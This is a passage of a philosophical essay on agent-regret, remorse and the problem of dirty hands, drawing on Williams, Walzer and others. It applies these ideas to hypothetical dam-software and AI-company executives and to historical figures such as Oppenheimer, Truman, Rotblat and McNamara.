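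Sussman objects that Wolf does not explain why the virtue should concern harms we cause more than harms we fail to prevent, or why we should not take equal pride in our lucky good deeds. He also thinks that if the feeling contains no self-reproach, it is only a wish that one had not been the driver. The driver's wife might share that wish, and it gives him no reason to approach the parents.

Telech (2022) argues in *Relation-Regret and Associative Luck* that everyone in this debate follows Williams in being too individualistic. Sue Klebold's son was one of the two students who carried out the 1999 massacre at Columbine High School. She believes she was a loving and attentive mother, and Telech assumes for the sake of argument that she was not at fault, but she wrote a memoir partly to apologise to the victims' families. Rainer Hoess, a grandson of the commandant of Auschwitz, was born years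 after the war but reports guilt and shame. He wept when a survivor told him "You didn't do it", although he had always known that.

Telech calls this feeling relation-regret. He thinks agent-regret is fitting because what we do, even by accident, becomes part of who we are, and our families and other groups are part of who we are too. He borrows Sussman's idea of blameless enemies to explain why people with such feelings want to make amends. The two ideas are stronger together. The driver's act matters to him because it is now part of his life, as it would be even if he had killed the hermit, and it moves him to apologise because it has come between him and the child's parents. He need not believe anything false to feel this way, since "I killed him" is true and he can think it with horror without thinking that he is to blame.

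### The case against painful regret

Even if such feelings involve no mistake, people might be better off without them. Spinoza argued in his *Ethics* (1677) that repentance does not come from reason, and that a person who repents is wretched twice over, because he first acted badly and then grieves about it. Bittner (1992), in *Is It Reasonable to Regret Things One Did?*, revived the argument and answered his title's question with a no. The argument runs roughly as follows:

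1. The past act has already done its harm, and no feeling can undo it.
2. Suffering over the act adds another harm, this time to the person who did it.
3. Everything useful that regret leads to, such as admitting the fault, compensating the victims and acting better in future, is possible without suffering.
4. So it is not reasonable to suffer over what one has done.

The third premise is somewhat persuasive when applied to leaders. After an accident at a chemical plant, an executive who lies awake in anguish may be worse at finding the faulty valve than a calm deputy who simply wants to know what went wrong.

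Spinoza himself thought that premise was false of most people. He wrote that because people seldom live by reason, repentance does them more good than harm. On this view, remorse is a useful motive for people who lack a better one, and the dispute becomes an empirical one about what remorse leads people to do.

A better reply is that remorse should not be judged by its usefulness. A widow's grief adds suffering and repairs nothing, but few of us think it unreasonable. It is a fitting response to her loss. Philosophers call a feeling fitting when it represents its object correctly, as fear does when its object is dangerous. Remorse is fitting when the person who feels it has wronged someone.

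Bittner could answer that a feeling may be fitting and still not worth having, but being pained by a death one has caused is part of understanding it. An executive might do everything Bittner recommends without feeling any pain. She admits to a mother that her negligence killed the woman's daughter, explains what the company has changed and hands over a cheque. The mother could reasonably suspect that the executive knows the facts but has not taken in what they mean. The third premise therefore requires keeping the understanding while removing the pain that belongs to it. Williams thought it would be "a kind of insanity" never to have such feelings towards anyone.

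This reply does not justify all the suffering people go through. Williams allowed that there is room for "irrational and self-punitive excess". If an executive's anguish has begun to distract her from the people she harmed, Bittner is right that she would do better without it.

### Four executives

Suppose that four people run companies that make software for opening and closing the gates of large dams.

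Suppose Amina leads the development of a system that controls a dam's gates. She pays for every test the engineers recommend and invites outsiders to attack the system. The towns downstream, which the dam protects from floods, vote to install it. One night a fault that no known test could have found opens the gates, and forty people drown. Agent-regret is the fitting response for Amina. Guilt and remorse would be misplaced because she did nothing wrong, and a spectator's regret would be too little. If she feels at peace as soon as the insurer has paid the families, she fails Williams's test. But Amina should not be the one to decide whether she was blameless. Until an independent inquiry clears her, she has good reason to take seriously the possibility that she owes the families remorse.

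Boris is negligent and lucky. He skipped the tests to meet a deadline and told the towns that his company had done them, and the gates have worked perfectly for ten years. He has caused no deaths, so he has none to feel agent-regret about. Wolf holds that guilt is the right response for someone who did wrong but luckily caused no damage. Remorse fits too, because lying to the towns and putting them in danger were wrong whatever happened afterwards. Williams makes a similar point about a trustee who gambles with children's money. The trustee had no right to do it even if the children would get all the winnings, and winning does nothing to answer that complaint. Boris need not feel like a man who has drowned forty people, but he should run the tests now and tell the towns the truth. If he sees that he has cut corners all his life, shame would fit as well.

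During a storm, Clara's dam was about to burst, which would have killed thousands of people. She ordered the gates opened, knowing that the water would drown twelve people whom nobody could reach in time. She acted rightly, and agent-regret fits her even though she acted on purpose. Williams notes that a person who regrets an act must wish the situation had been different, perhaps so that she never faced the choice, but need not wish she had chosen differently. *The Purity of Agent-Regret* (2021) goes further and argues that a person can regret her own part in something without regretting the result. Clara may be glad that somebody opened the gates and still wish that it had not been her.

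Philosophers disagree about whether Clara should feel anything stronger. Sussman thinks remorse would be a mistake because she did no wrong, though she may owe the families an explanation and should let them be angry with her. *How Should One Feel?* argues that a truly admirable person who faced a moral dilemma would not feel guilt, remorse or even regret, because she would see that her moral role was marginal, whatever she had caused. This may be true of a passer-by who has to pull a lever in somebody else's emergency, but it is harder to believe of people who lead the development of a technology, since they often helped to create the emergency. If Clara persuaded the dam's owners that her software made it safe to keep the reservoir fuller, her role was not marginal. Other philosophers think she wronged the twelve even if she had to act as she did, in which case remorse could fit her too.

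David's predecessor took a shortcut in the software, and the gates fail on David's second day, before anyone has told him about the shortcut. He did not cause the deaths, so he has no reason for agent-regret, guilt or remorse. But we would be surprised if he felt no more than a newspaper reader would. Ferguson (2024), in *Feeling Responsible*, describes a schoolgirl, Martha, who learns that her grandfather was an engineer on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. She knows she is not to blame for Hiroshima, but she feels differently about it from then on. Ferguson calls this social-regret and treats it as a prompt for Martha to think about what she might do, without claiming that she has a duty to feel it.

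David is less innocent than Martha in one respect, because he chose to join the company and earns his living from what it sells. On Telech's account, how much he should feel depends on how far the company has become part of who he is. After two days it may hardly matter to him, whereas someone who had worked there for thirty years might fittingly feel ashamed. Resigning would not immediately free him from this kind of regret, because leaving a group takes time and is often a way of expressing the regret. Whatever he feels, he has the duties of a chief executive. If he learns about the shortcut and leaves the same software running at other dams, the next deaths will be his own doing, and remorse will be as fitting for him as it would have been for his predecessor.

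### Harms that have not happened yet

All four executives were looking back, but the leader of a company that may one day cause a catastrophe has to decide how to feel while nothing has gone wrong. Remorse is for wrongs already done, so she cannot feel it for the catastrophe, but she can feel it for the risk if she has put people in danger without a good enough reason or a fair procedure. Imposing the risk in that way is already a wrong, whether or not a catastrophe follows. Boris, for example, could have known whether he should be sorry a week after the gates went into service, without waiting ten years to see what happened.

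*An encompassing account of regret* (2025) argues that regret can be fitting for more than the past, and for more than our own mistakes or what we have caused. A woman whose friend is dying can already regret that he will not see his daughter grow up. A leader who thinks a disaster is likely might regret it in the same way. But if she can still prevent the disaster, her time would be better spent on that than on mourning, and mourning might be a way of treating her own future choices as beyond her control.

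Fear is a better name for what a leader should feel about future harm. It is about a danger rather than a loss, and it moves people to prevent harm instead of making up for it. Jonas thought we have a duty to cultivate this feeling.

She might also ask whether she would regret going ahead. This anticipated regret is a prediction about a feeling, and it can be wrong. The philosopher John Rawls advised people to act so that they need never blame themselves, however things turn out. Williams objected that our choices help to form the person who will later judge them. An executive who spends twenty years building a technology will probably owe her friends, wealth and view of the world to that work, and she may look back contentedly on a decision she would have condemned at the start. So not expecting to regret a choice is weak evidence that it is right.

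If the technology kills everyone, nobody will be left to regret it, so anticipated regret gives a leader no reason to avoid that outcome. She would do better to ask whether she can justify the risk today to the people who bear it.

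## Remorse for justified wrongs in public office

Clara, who opened a dam's gates to save thousands of people and drowned twelve, decided rightly but may still have wronged the twelve. Political philosophers discuss such cases as the problem of dirty hands. The American political theorist Michael Walzer (1973), in *Political Action*, took the name from a play by Jean-Paul Sartre, in which a communist leader called Hoederer asks, "Do you think you can govern innocently?" The problem consists of three claims that cannot all be true:

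1. A leader sometimes ought, all things considered, to do something terrible, because every alternative is worse.
2. A leader who does it does wrong.
3. Nobody does wrong by doing what they ought, all things considered, to do.

Absolutists, who think that some acts are forbidden whatever the consequences, reject the first claim. Utilitarians reject the second, because they think the best available act cannot be wrong. Walzer rejects the third. If he is correct, remorse can be appropriate even for someone who made the right decision.

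### The ward boss and the prisoner

In Walzer's first case, a decent candidate can win an important election only with the help of a dishonest ward boss, a local party organiser who controls votes. In return, the boss wants a say in who gets school construction contracts over the next four years. The candidate refuses even to discuss the deal with his aides. Walzer does not find this reluctance very interesting if the thought of the deal merely makes the candidate feel unclean, but the candidate may have reasons for it. Some of his supporters back him because they believe he would never make such a deal, and he may suspect that he cares more about his own career than about the cause. Walzer hopes the candidate will overcome these scruples, but also wants this particular man to make the deal "because he has scruples about it".

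In the second case, a politician has won office by promising to end a colonial war. Rebels have hidden bombs in apartment buildings, set to go off within 24 hours. The police have caught a rebel leader who probably knows where the bombs are, and they ask the politician to authorise torture. He does, although he believes that torture is wrong "not just sometimes, but always". Walzer compares him with St Augustine's melancholy soldier, who is sad to kill in a just war but does not think it wrong. Sadness is not enough for the politician, because by his own standards he has committed "a moral crime". Walzer argues that only his willingness to acknowledge his guilt can show us that he is neither too good nor too bad for politics.

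The two cases differ greatly in what is at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* points out that a crooked building contract is a much smaller wrong than torture, and that losing an election is hardly an emergency. Walzer later narrowed his view to allow leaders to dirty their hands only when their community's survival was at stake, a standard that neither of his original cases meets. The torture case also assumes knowledge that a real leader would lack, since the police can only suspect that they have the right man, and people under torture say many false things. The case shows what might follow if torture were certain to save the residents, but it does not show that any actual leader should order it.

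### Machiavelli, Weber and Camus

Walzer finds three pictures of the leader with dirty hands, which differ in what he feels and what he pays.

| Model | What the leader feels | What he pays | Who sets the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavelli's prince | No guilt that anyone can see | Nothing if he succeeds | Nobody |
| Max Weber's tragic hero | Lasting inner torment | His peace of mind, perhaps his soul | He does |
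| Albert Camus's assassins | Guilt that ends with the penalty | His life | The state that executes him |

Machiavelli taught that a good man who wants to found or reform a republic must learn "how not to be good". Walzer takes this to mean that cruelty remains bad even when it succeeds and we forget it. If good results made cruelty right, as people often take Machiavelli to mean, the prince would only be learning a harder way to be good. Machiavelli never says what the prince thinks of himself afterwards, though Walzer guesses that he enjoys his glory.

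In his lecture "Politics as a Vocation", the German sociologist Max Weber contrasted people who do what is right and leave the results to God with people who answer for the foreseeable results of what they do. He argued that a politician has to be the second kind of person and, because politics involves violence, will have to do things that endanger his soul. Weber's politician knows this when he chooses politics, but he has a conscience and still suffers for what he does for the rest of his life.

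Walzer admires this self-awareness but thinks private suffering is not enough. The politician says nobody can know how much he suffers for doing his duty, and he is right, since "he himself fixes the price he pays". We may suspect him of hypocrisy, or of enjoying his pain. Even if he is sincere, only his capacity for suffering limits his crimes. Walzer thinks such suffering sometimes needs public expression because, like punishment, it confirms that the act was wrong. It also needs a limit, because nobody wants a ruler who believes he has already lost his soul. A leader who has committed a particular crime should receive a particular penalty and then be done with it.

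In Walzer's third model, drawn from Camus's play *The Just Assassins*, the wrongdoer accepts punishment. The play's heroes are Russian revolutionaries who kill for their cause and go willingly to their execution, which they believe atones for the killing. Walzer finds the play extreme but compares its idea to civil disobedience, in which people break a law on principle and accept the punishment. He prefers this model to the other two because deciding on a fitting penalty requires looking closely at what the leader did. He admits, however, that a politician who breaks moral rules for reasons of state rarely faces anyone with the authority to punish him.

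### The victims' complaint

In *Politics and Moral Character*, Williams mostly discusses what he calls the squalid end of the subject, such as misleading statements, broken promises and deals with unpleasant allies. He asks what the victims can say afterwards. If you break a lunch appointment to save a drowning child and explain why, your friend would be unreasonable to go on complaining. But if a minister promises a fishing town that its harbour will stay open, then closes it to win the votes she needs for a hospital bill, the townspeople can justly complain that she used them, even if the bill is worth it and they agree that it is. Williams would worry about a minister who sincerely thought their complaint rested on a misunderstanding.

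He calls what is left the "moral remainder". Victims who are politicians have less to complain about, since they know politics is rough, but this does not apply to the fishermen. If the hospitals flourish, the minister will be relieved and the fishermen may decide to forgive her, but the good outcome does not cancel the remainder, because "history has no powers of absolution", as Walzer puts it.

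The idea of a remainder makes the original puzzle less paradoxical. "Doing wrong" can mean making the wrong choice or wronging someone, and remorse requires only the second. The minister made the right choice but wronged the town. That is a contradiction only if the right choice can never wrong anyone, and the fishermen's case gives us good reason to doubt that.

Williams thinks politics is especially likely to leave a remainder, because politicians tend to justify their acts by large benefits, while their victims often lose something they had a right to. The benefits may also be very unlikely, and Williams warns that victims may find their rights violated "for the sake of an outside chance". Suppose a government can reveal the names of fifty informants it promised to protect. The informants will certainly die, but the disclosure has a 1% chance of bringing about a peace treaty that would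 save 100,000 lives. On average this saves 1,000 lives and kills fifty people, so a leader who looks only at averages will go ahead. But in 99 cases out of 100, the informants die for nothing. If the treaty would save ten million people, a chance of 1 in 10,000 would give the same average. The larger the benefit a leader can imagine, the smaller the chance that seems to justify betraying someone.

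### The use of reluctance

Williams also argues that such feelings are useful, because only leaders who are reluctant to do something discreditable when it is necessary have much chance of not doing it when it is unnecessary. No one has a disposition simply to be right every time. People judge through habits of feeling, and a group's habits determine which objections its members can raise in a meeting without looking foolish. A habit of reluctance is therefore "an essential obstacle against the happy acceptance of the intolerable".

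Suppose that aides bring a minister 100 proposals to deceive or betray someone and describe all of them as necessary, though only five are. A minister who feels no reluctance approves all 100 and commits 95 needless wrongs. A reluctant minister questions each proposal and approves four of the necessary ones and ten of the others. She avoids 85 needless wrongs but refuses one proposal she should have approved. If that proposal would have prevented a massacre, her reluctance may have done more harm than good. Reluctance is most useful when claims of necessity are often false and a mistaken refusal is seldom disastrous.

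Williams offers no data for his claim, which is a prediction about how people behave. His second reason for wanting reluctant leaders does not depend on that prediction. He thinks disquiet is a correct reaction even when the act is necessary, because the act still involves a real moral loss. But he does not want leaders to make a show of their disquiet: "Sackcloth is not suitable dress for politicians, least of all successful ones."

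### Tragic-remorse

None of the feelings philosophers usually distinguish seems quite right for Walzer's politician. Regret is too weak for someone who has ordered torture. Agent-regret also fits a blameless lorry driver, so it leaves out that the politician acted on purpose. Ordinary remorse might suggest that he had no justification. The political philosopher Stephen de Wijze therefore proposes a separate emotion, tragic-remorse, which he first defended in *Tragic-Remorse* (2005). A person who feels it recognises that she has violated something she cherishes, that she is morally stained as a result, and that circumstances left her no innocent option. It moves her to justify herself to the people she wronged and to repair what she can.

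On de Wijze's account, a person has dirty hands only when other people's immoral conduct forced her choice. The storm that threatened Clara's dam does not meet this condition, though tragic-remorse also fits other kinds of unavoidable wrongdoing. *The Problem of Dirty Hands in Democracies* (Nick, 2019) argues that tragic-remorse helps people to see what a situation requires of them, deliberate properly and make their behaviour intelligible to others. Nick also thinks that someone who faces a dirty-hands choice will dirty her hands whatever she does. If Walzer's politician refuses to authorise torture, for example, he abandons the people in the apartments.

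We probably don't need a new emotion. The minister who closed the harbour can feel ordinary remorse while believing that she had to close it. De Wijze's term "tragic-remorse" is useful because it draws attention to the circumstances. A leader who feels it should be able to say who or what took away her better options, and others can check whether she is right.

### The case against guilt

According to Walzer, the British philosopher R. M. Hare thought there was no real dilemma. The simple rules we learn as children, such as not to lie, sometimes conflict with what we conclude after more careful thought. In Hare's view, we should then act on that conclusion, and doing so is not wrong. He still expected a good person to feel guilty about breaking such a rule, because people who break rules without guilt will do it too often.

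Walzer replies that this kind of guilt is useful only to people who do not accept Hare's explanation of it. A minister who thinks that guilt exists to prevent hasty decisions has no reason to feel guilty after a careful one. Walzer admits that the minister might still feel it out of something like superstition. His reply shows that Hare's theory could undermine a feeling that Hare values, but not that the theory is false.

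According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kai Nielsen's *There is No Dilemma of Dirty Hands* (2007) argues that a leader who faces two evils should always choose the lesser. She will probably feel guilty, but that does not make her guilty. Walzer gives the example of armies that sometimes load a few of a firing squad's rifles with blanks, so that each soldier can think he may not have killed anyone. If the execution is just, we should be glad that this spares soldiers who have done no wrong some pain. But suppose one of them believes the prisoner is innocent and takes part for some overriding political reason. If the blanks comfort him, he cannot have taken his belief very seriously.

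The example shows that some guilt rests on a belief about what one has done, and that a trick should not remove it, but it does not show that the belief is true. In *Are 'Dirty Hands' Possible?* (2022), de Wijze argues that tragic-remorse is evidence about morality, but Nielsen can reply that the emotion is the mistake he is trying to correct. The tortured prisoner's complaint is better evidence, because explaining to him the calculation behind the torture would not give him a reason to drop it. Nielsen might agree that the prisoner deserves an explanation, medical care and compensation. If so, the remaining disagreement is mostly about whether to call the act a wrong.

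Tillyris (2019), in *Dirty Hands and Suffering*, accepts that good politicians do wrong and must recognise the harm involved, but denies that they need to suffer for it. People who choose politics know in advance that it will involve compromise and betrayal, so they should not react to these as unexpected misfortunes. Demanding that politicians suffer may also defeat its own purpose, because some decent ones will grow numb and others will leave. Tim Farron, for example, resigned as leader of Britain's Liberal Democrats because he felt torn between his faith and his office. Tillyris suspects that philosophers who expect anguish have inherited Plato's idea that a healthy soul is free of conflict. He sees no reason to believe this and thinks some people find inner conflict invigorating.

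Tillyris's real-life example is Winston Churchill, who wrote of "the inward excitement which comes from a prolonged balancing of terrible things". But Tillyris also cites the scholar Alex Bellamy, who found no sign that Churchill had moral concerns about bombing German cities when the campaign began. If that is right, Churchill is a poor example of someone who calmly recognised the wrong involved in his decisions. The argument about Plato also leaves out one source of the pain, since the minister who closed the harbour may be upset about the fishermen even if her soul is not in conflict.

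Tillyris is more persuasive about public contrition. When voters demand that politicians display the right feelings, they reward whoever is best at displaying them, which fits Walzer's own suspicion of the suffering servant. A leader can acknowledge a wrong without visible emotion, and the victims may learn more from what she offers to do about it than from how she appears to feel.

A newer objection concerns what happens when leaders believe the theory of dirty hands. Hall (2026), in *Seductions of Power*, asks who is supposed to learn from it. Leaders and their advisers constantly claim that some terrible act is necessary, and they are usually wrong. Weber called vanity the "mortal enemy" of good political conduct, and Hall thinks the theory appeals to a politician's vanity by letting him see himself as a martyr who ruins himself for others. Torturers, too, often think of themselves as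 patriots doing an unpleasant duty. A responsible leader who knows this will strongly resist anyone who tells her that this time the act is necessary. Responsible citizens will be just as suspicious, and they seldom have the information to judge whether she was right.

Hall does not deny that such a case could arise. His argument strengthens Williams's case for reluctance, but Williams wants leaders to feel pain at a necessary wrong, while Hall wants them to doubt that it is necessary. A leader can feel that pain deeply and still be mistaken in thinking the wrong is necessary, and her pain may even reassure her that she is acting for the right reasons.

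### From ministers to executives

Williams says discreditable acts of this kind are "in no way confined to politics". They arise wherever people bargain over large interests without clear rules, including in "a lot of business of the more active variety". He thinks the public judges politicians more harshly because they claim to serve moral ends. By that reasoning, the public should also judge harshly any AI company that says it works for the benefit of humanity.

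Suppose Elena runs an AI company and has promised independent testers two months with every new model. A careless rival is about to win the contract to run a country's hospitals. Elena breaks her promise, releases her model untested and wins the contract, believing that patients will be safer with her company. She resembles Walzer's candidate, who makes a shabby deal now so that he can do good later. But the candidate committed himself to trying to win when he decided to run, and his supporters are counting on him to do so, whereas no patient asked Elena to win the contract. She may still be right that her rival is worse, but that is a version of the safer-hands defence, and by skipping the tests she has given up much of the evidence for it.

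Suppose hackers seize control of the company's software in several cities' waterworks and are about to poison the water. Elena can stop them only by switching the software off everywhere, including in hospitals, where some patients will die. She should switch it off. Her justification does not depend on her title or on anyone's vote, since anyone who could switch it off would have the same justification. The dead patients' families would still have a complaint, and a stronger one if she had decided against a separate system for hospitals to save money.

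An election does less to justify dirty hands than it may seem to. Dennis Thompson, whom Nick quotes, says that an official does wrong "not only for us, but with our consent". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that authorising someone to do a job does not authorise every means of doing it. If you hire a debt collector, you have not agreed to let him torture the debtor. Many citizens also oppose what their leaders do, and the victims, such as a captured rebel or civilians under a bombing raid, have often given no mandate. An election does give a politician a duty to protect the people who chose her, so she may fail them by keeping her hands clean. Her voters may also share some of the blame for what she does.

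Elena has no such duty to the public at large beyond not endangering it and helping where she easily can. Her shareholders, like the debt collector's client, authorised her to make money. Business may sometimes force dreadful choices on her, but she cannot claim a politician's special licence to make them. She might say that the stakes are as high as a nation's survival. Amodei comes close to saying this when he warns that authoritarian powers may build AI first. But Walzer's later argument concerns what governments owe their own communities, and a company cannot give itself a government's role by predicting a catastrophe. Hall's suspicion also applies to the prediction, because the person making it leads one of the companies that would benefit if people believed it.

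Politicians, like people in business, can gain personally from their work. Walzer observes that a politician "cannot serve us without serving himself", since success brings power and glory. The candidate cannot give back the office he won through a corrupt deal without giving up the good he meant to do with it, whereas Elena can give away the bonus she earned from the contract and keep running the hospitals safely. If she keeps the bonus, the patients have reason to doubt that she acted for their sake.

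De Wijze's point about circumstances also counts against some executives. Elena may say that her rival forced her to release early, but her early release also pressures the rival to hurry, so she helps create the necessity she cites. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that a leader who pleads necessity has a duty to change the circumstances so that nobody has to do the same again. A chief executive who blames competition but lobbies against industry-wide rules neglects that duty.

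Williams's other arguments apply to executives at least as well as to ministers. Elena's victims can complain that she wronged them, and her remorse would be fitting. His warning about outside chances is especially relevant because, for someone who expects her technology to cure most diseases, that benefit multiplied by a very small probability can still outweigh almost any injury to particular people. Reluctance is at least as valuable in a company, where bonuses reward people for overcoming it. Williams asks what kind of person a political system tends to promote, and a board could ask the same about its managers. He adds that we should not simply look for leaders who would do the dirty work themselves, because "they might be far too willing to order it".

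Walzer's idea of a penalty may suit executives better than politicians because a chief executive, unlike most heads of government, answers to a board that can dismiss her and withhold her pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises an objection to punishing politicians for dirty hands: citizens who wanted the act done, and enjoyed the results, would be hypocrites to punish the person who did it. The public never asked Elena to break her promise to the testers, so it can demand a penalty without hypocrisy, but her shareholders would find that harder if they had already taken the dividends.

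## Remorse among atomic scientists and war leaders

Walzer invented his politician, so he could say what the man felt. We can only infer real leaders' feelings from what they did and what they said, often years later and to an audience. Misquotations have made this harder.

### Oppenheimer and Truman

The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer directed Los Alamos, the secret American laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. In August 1945 two of them killed about 120,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and tens of thousands more died later from radiation.

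In a 1965 television documentary, Oppenheimer said that at the first atomic test, three weeks before Hiroshima, he had thought of a line from Hindu scripture, "I am become death, the destroyer of worlds". In the scripture, a god speaks the line to persuade a reluctant prince to do his duty and fight. Still, people often treat Oppenheimer's quotation as an expression of remorse, as Shaked does in *From nuclear fallout to emoji callouts*, a popular article about inventors who regret their inventions.

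A lecture Oppenheimer gave in 1947 is better evidence. In the published text, *Physics in the Contemporary World* (Oppenheimer, 1948), he wrote that "the physicists have known sin" and could not lose this knowledge. They felt a "peculiarly intimate responsibility" for the bomb because its physics had come directly from their laboratories and journals. This was a guarded admission of guilt, although Time reported it as a frank one. Oppenheimer was writing about physicists in general, and he did not say that they should have refused the work. He also remarked drily that nobody had been more "prolix" than physicists about their sense of responsibility.

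In Tokyo in 1960, Oppenheimer told reporters that he did not regret his part in the bomb's technical success. According to *American Prometheus* (2005), the biography by Kai Bird and Martin Sherwin, he said he did feel bad, but no worse that night than the night before. Like Clara at the dam, he could feel bad about what he did without wishing he had done otherwise.

Critics also quote Oppenheimer's remark that when you see something "technically sweet" you go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only afterwards. The 2023 essay *the Oppenheimer Principle revisited* uses the remark to criticise the heads of AI companies, and says they have "a trained incapacity to think morally". Oppenheimer made it at his 1954 security hearing, mainly to explain why his view of the hydrogen bomb had changed. In 1949 a committee he chaired had advised against a crash programme to build one,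 on moral and technical grounds. By 1951 physicists had a much better design, and at the hearing he called the new programme "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that" (*In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, ed. Polenberg, 2002).

The critics are partly right, because he added that it had been the same with the atomic bomb. However, he was under suspicion in part because he had opposed the hydrogen bomb, so he had a reason to stress how readily he had changed his mind.

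Oppenheimer's record is mixed. In June 1945 he and three other scientists advised the government that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use" of the bomb. After the war he was the main thinker behind the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946, which proposed putting the dangerous parts of nuclear technology under an international authority. The United States took a version of the plan to the United Nations, but the Soviet Union rejected it. Bunk's *Cry Baby Scientist* credits Oppenheimer as the report's main thinker but harshly criticizes his postwar record as a whole.

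When President Harry Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb, Oppenheimer offered to resign as the committee's chairman. According to *The Oppenheimer Case*, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission refused, and Oppenheimer stayed on as an adviser to a programme he had opposed. He later lost his official influence when the commission suspended his security clearance in December 1953 and revoked it after a hearing, as Breaking Energy recounts.

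Oppenheimer's most famous expression of guilt may have hurt his cause. On 25 October 1945 he met Truman, hoping to win his support for international control of nuclear energy. Contingent Magazine's *Blood on Our Hands* (2023) compares the surviving accounts of the meeting. Truman asked when the Soviet Union would have a bomb, and when Oppenheimer said he did not know, Truman answered, "Never," though the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. After this exchange, Oppenheimer said something about blood on hands. He may have meant his own, or he may have said that some scientists felt this way, since he sometimes attributed his own thoughts to other people.

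In a memo six months later, Truman called Oppenheimer a "cry baby" scientist. That December he told a group of officials that he had told Oppenheimer the blood was on his, Truman's, hands and "to let me worry about that". The story that he offered Oppenheimer a handkerchief is probably an embellishment. An especially crude version of his insult, which went viral in 2023, comes from a book in which it seems to have been translated back into English from French. Much of the legend goes back to the diplomat Dean Acheson, who later claimed to have been at the meeting but was not.

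Oppenheimer had come to discuss a policy, but Truman remembered the hand-wringing. Oppenheimer probably lost some goodwill as a result, although Truman had already shown by saying "Never" that he would be hard to persuade. Contingent Magazine suggests that Truman was annoyed because Oppenheimer, in claiming the guilt for the bomb, was also claiming the credit.

Truman never publicly expressed regret for the bombings. But on 10 August 1945, the day after Nagasaki, he told his cabinet he had ordered a halt to atomic attacks. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, wrote in his diary that Truman found the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people too horrible, and did not like killing "all those kids". Truman may have had other reasons, since Japan offered to surrender that day. Still, the diary is unusually direct evidence that a leader's feelings affected a decision.

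### Scientists who acted before Hiroshima

Most of the scientists at Los Alamos put off the moral questions. Hans Bethe, who led the laboratory's theoretical work, testified in 1954 that the scientists there began to think about the moral implications only when the bomb fell on Japan. A few people elsewhere in the project had started earlier.

Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and helped persuade the American government to begin atomic research. In 1945 he tried to stop the government from using the bomb on Japanese cities. He was one of seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory who signed the Franck Report of 11 June 1945. James Franck, who chaired the committee that wrote the report, had joined the project on the understanding that he could give someone senior his views on the bomb's use.

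The Franck Report mainly warned of a future arms race. It argued that other countries would learn to build atomic bombs within a few years, whatever the United States kept secret, and that only an international agreement could then prevent the race. The signatories believed a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust such an agreement needed, so they wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb first, in a desert or on a barren island, in front of observers from many countries. Five days later Oppenheimer's panel reported that it could not think of a demonstration likely to end the war.

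In July, Szilard and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. Officials held on to it, and Truman almost certainly never saw it. The physicist Edward Teller later said that Oppenheimer had talked him out of circulating the petition at Los Alamos.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, left before the bomb was finished. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he wrote that he had joined because he feared that Hitler would build a bomb first. When he learned late in 1944 that Germany had given up its programme, he asked to go home. He thought that some of his colleagues stayed because they were curious about the science and others because they feared harming their careers, but that most were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

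Rotblat's exit had little effect on anyone else because he agreed not to discuss his reasons. He told colleagues that he was worried about his wife, who was trapped in Poland, which was true. A historian interviewed by Voices of the Manhattan Project could recall only one scientist, not Rotblat, who left Los Alamos for good before the bomb was certain to work. A resignation cannot start the kind of spiral that Glover hoped a refusal might begin if the reasons for it are kept secret.

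Rotblat later made up for this silence. In 1955 he helped launch Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein's manifesto against nuclear war, and in 1957 he co-founded the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Historians often credit the conferences with contributing to the partial nuclear test ban of 1963, though governments negotiated it and nobody can say how much difference the scientists made.

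None of these early objectors prevented the bombing, so acting early did not have better results than late regret. But acting early still counts for more when we judge the people involved. Rotblat stopped working on the bomb when his reason for taking part, the fear of a German bomb, disappeared. Oppenheimer shared that fear, but he testified that his laboratory never worked harder than after Germany surrendered. His remorse in 1947 could not change what he had done in the summer of 1945, when he could still have supported a demonstration.

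But acting early does not cancel a person's causal responsibility. Szilard had helped to start the project, and he later wrote a short story in which he stands trial as a war criminal. Late action can still have value. In 1945, Oppenheimer's fame gave him access to the president that Rotblat lacked, and Oppenheimer used it to argue for international control.

### McNamara

Robert McNamara ran America's war in Vietnam as secretary of defence from 1961 to 1968. In his memoir *In Retrospect* (1995), he wrote that he and his colleagues had been "wrong, terribly wrong". Years before he left office, he had come to doubt that the United States could win by military force. In November 1967 he advised President Lyndon Johnson to stop bombing North Vietnam and send no more troops. Johnson rejected the advice, and McNamara left to run the World Bank. He did not speak against the war in public while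 it lasted, and more than half of the roughly 58,000 Americans who died in it died after he left office.

McNamara's admission was also narrower than the famous phrase suggests. He described an error "not of values and intentions but of judgment and capabilities". A general could say the same about any campaign he planned badly. In those words, McNamara expressed regret for a mistake rather than remorse toward the people he had wronged, including the families of two million or more Vietnamese dead.

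McNamara went further about the Second World War in the documentary *The Fog of War* (2003). As a young officer he had analysed bombing operations for General Curtis LeMay, whose aircraft burned about 100,000 people to death in Tokyo in one night in March 1945. LeMay had said that if America lost the war, they would all be prosecuted as war criminals. McNamara said he thought LeMay was right, and that both of them had been "behaving as war criminals". He said this 58 years later, when LeMay was dead and prosecution was no longer a real possibility. When the director asked at the end of the film whether he felt guilty about Vietnam, McNamara declined to answer.

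Many critics thought the memoir did more for McNamara than for his victims. *The New York Times* dismissed it in an editorial as "prime-time apology and stale tears, three decades late". McNamara argued that attacking the president's policy after resigning would have violated his responsibility to the president and his oath of office. That may explain his discretion in 1968, but it is a poor explanation for another 27 years of silence.

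McNamara had done something more useful to the public earlier, in 1967, when he commissioned a secret history of how the United States had come to be fighting in Vietnam. Daniel Ellsberg, one of the analysts who worked on it, leaked it in 1971, and newspapers published it as the Pentagon Papers. Readers learned while the war was still going on that their governments had misled them. McNamara had not planned the leak, but it was possible only because he had ordered an honest record.

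### Eatherly and Anders

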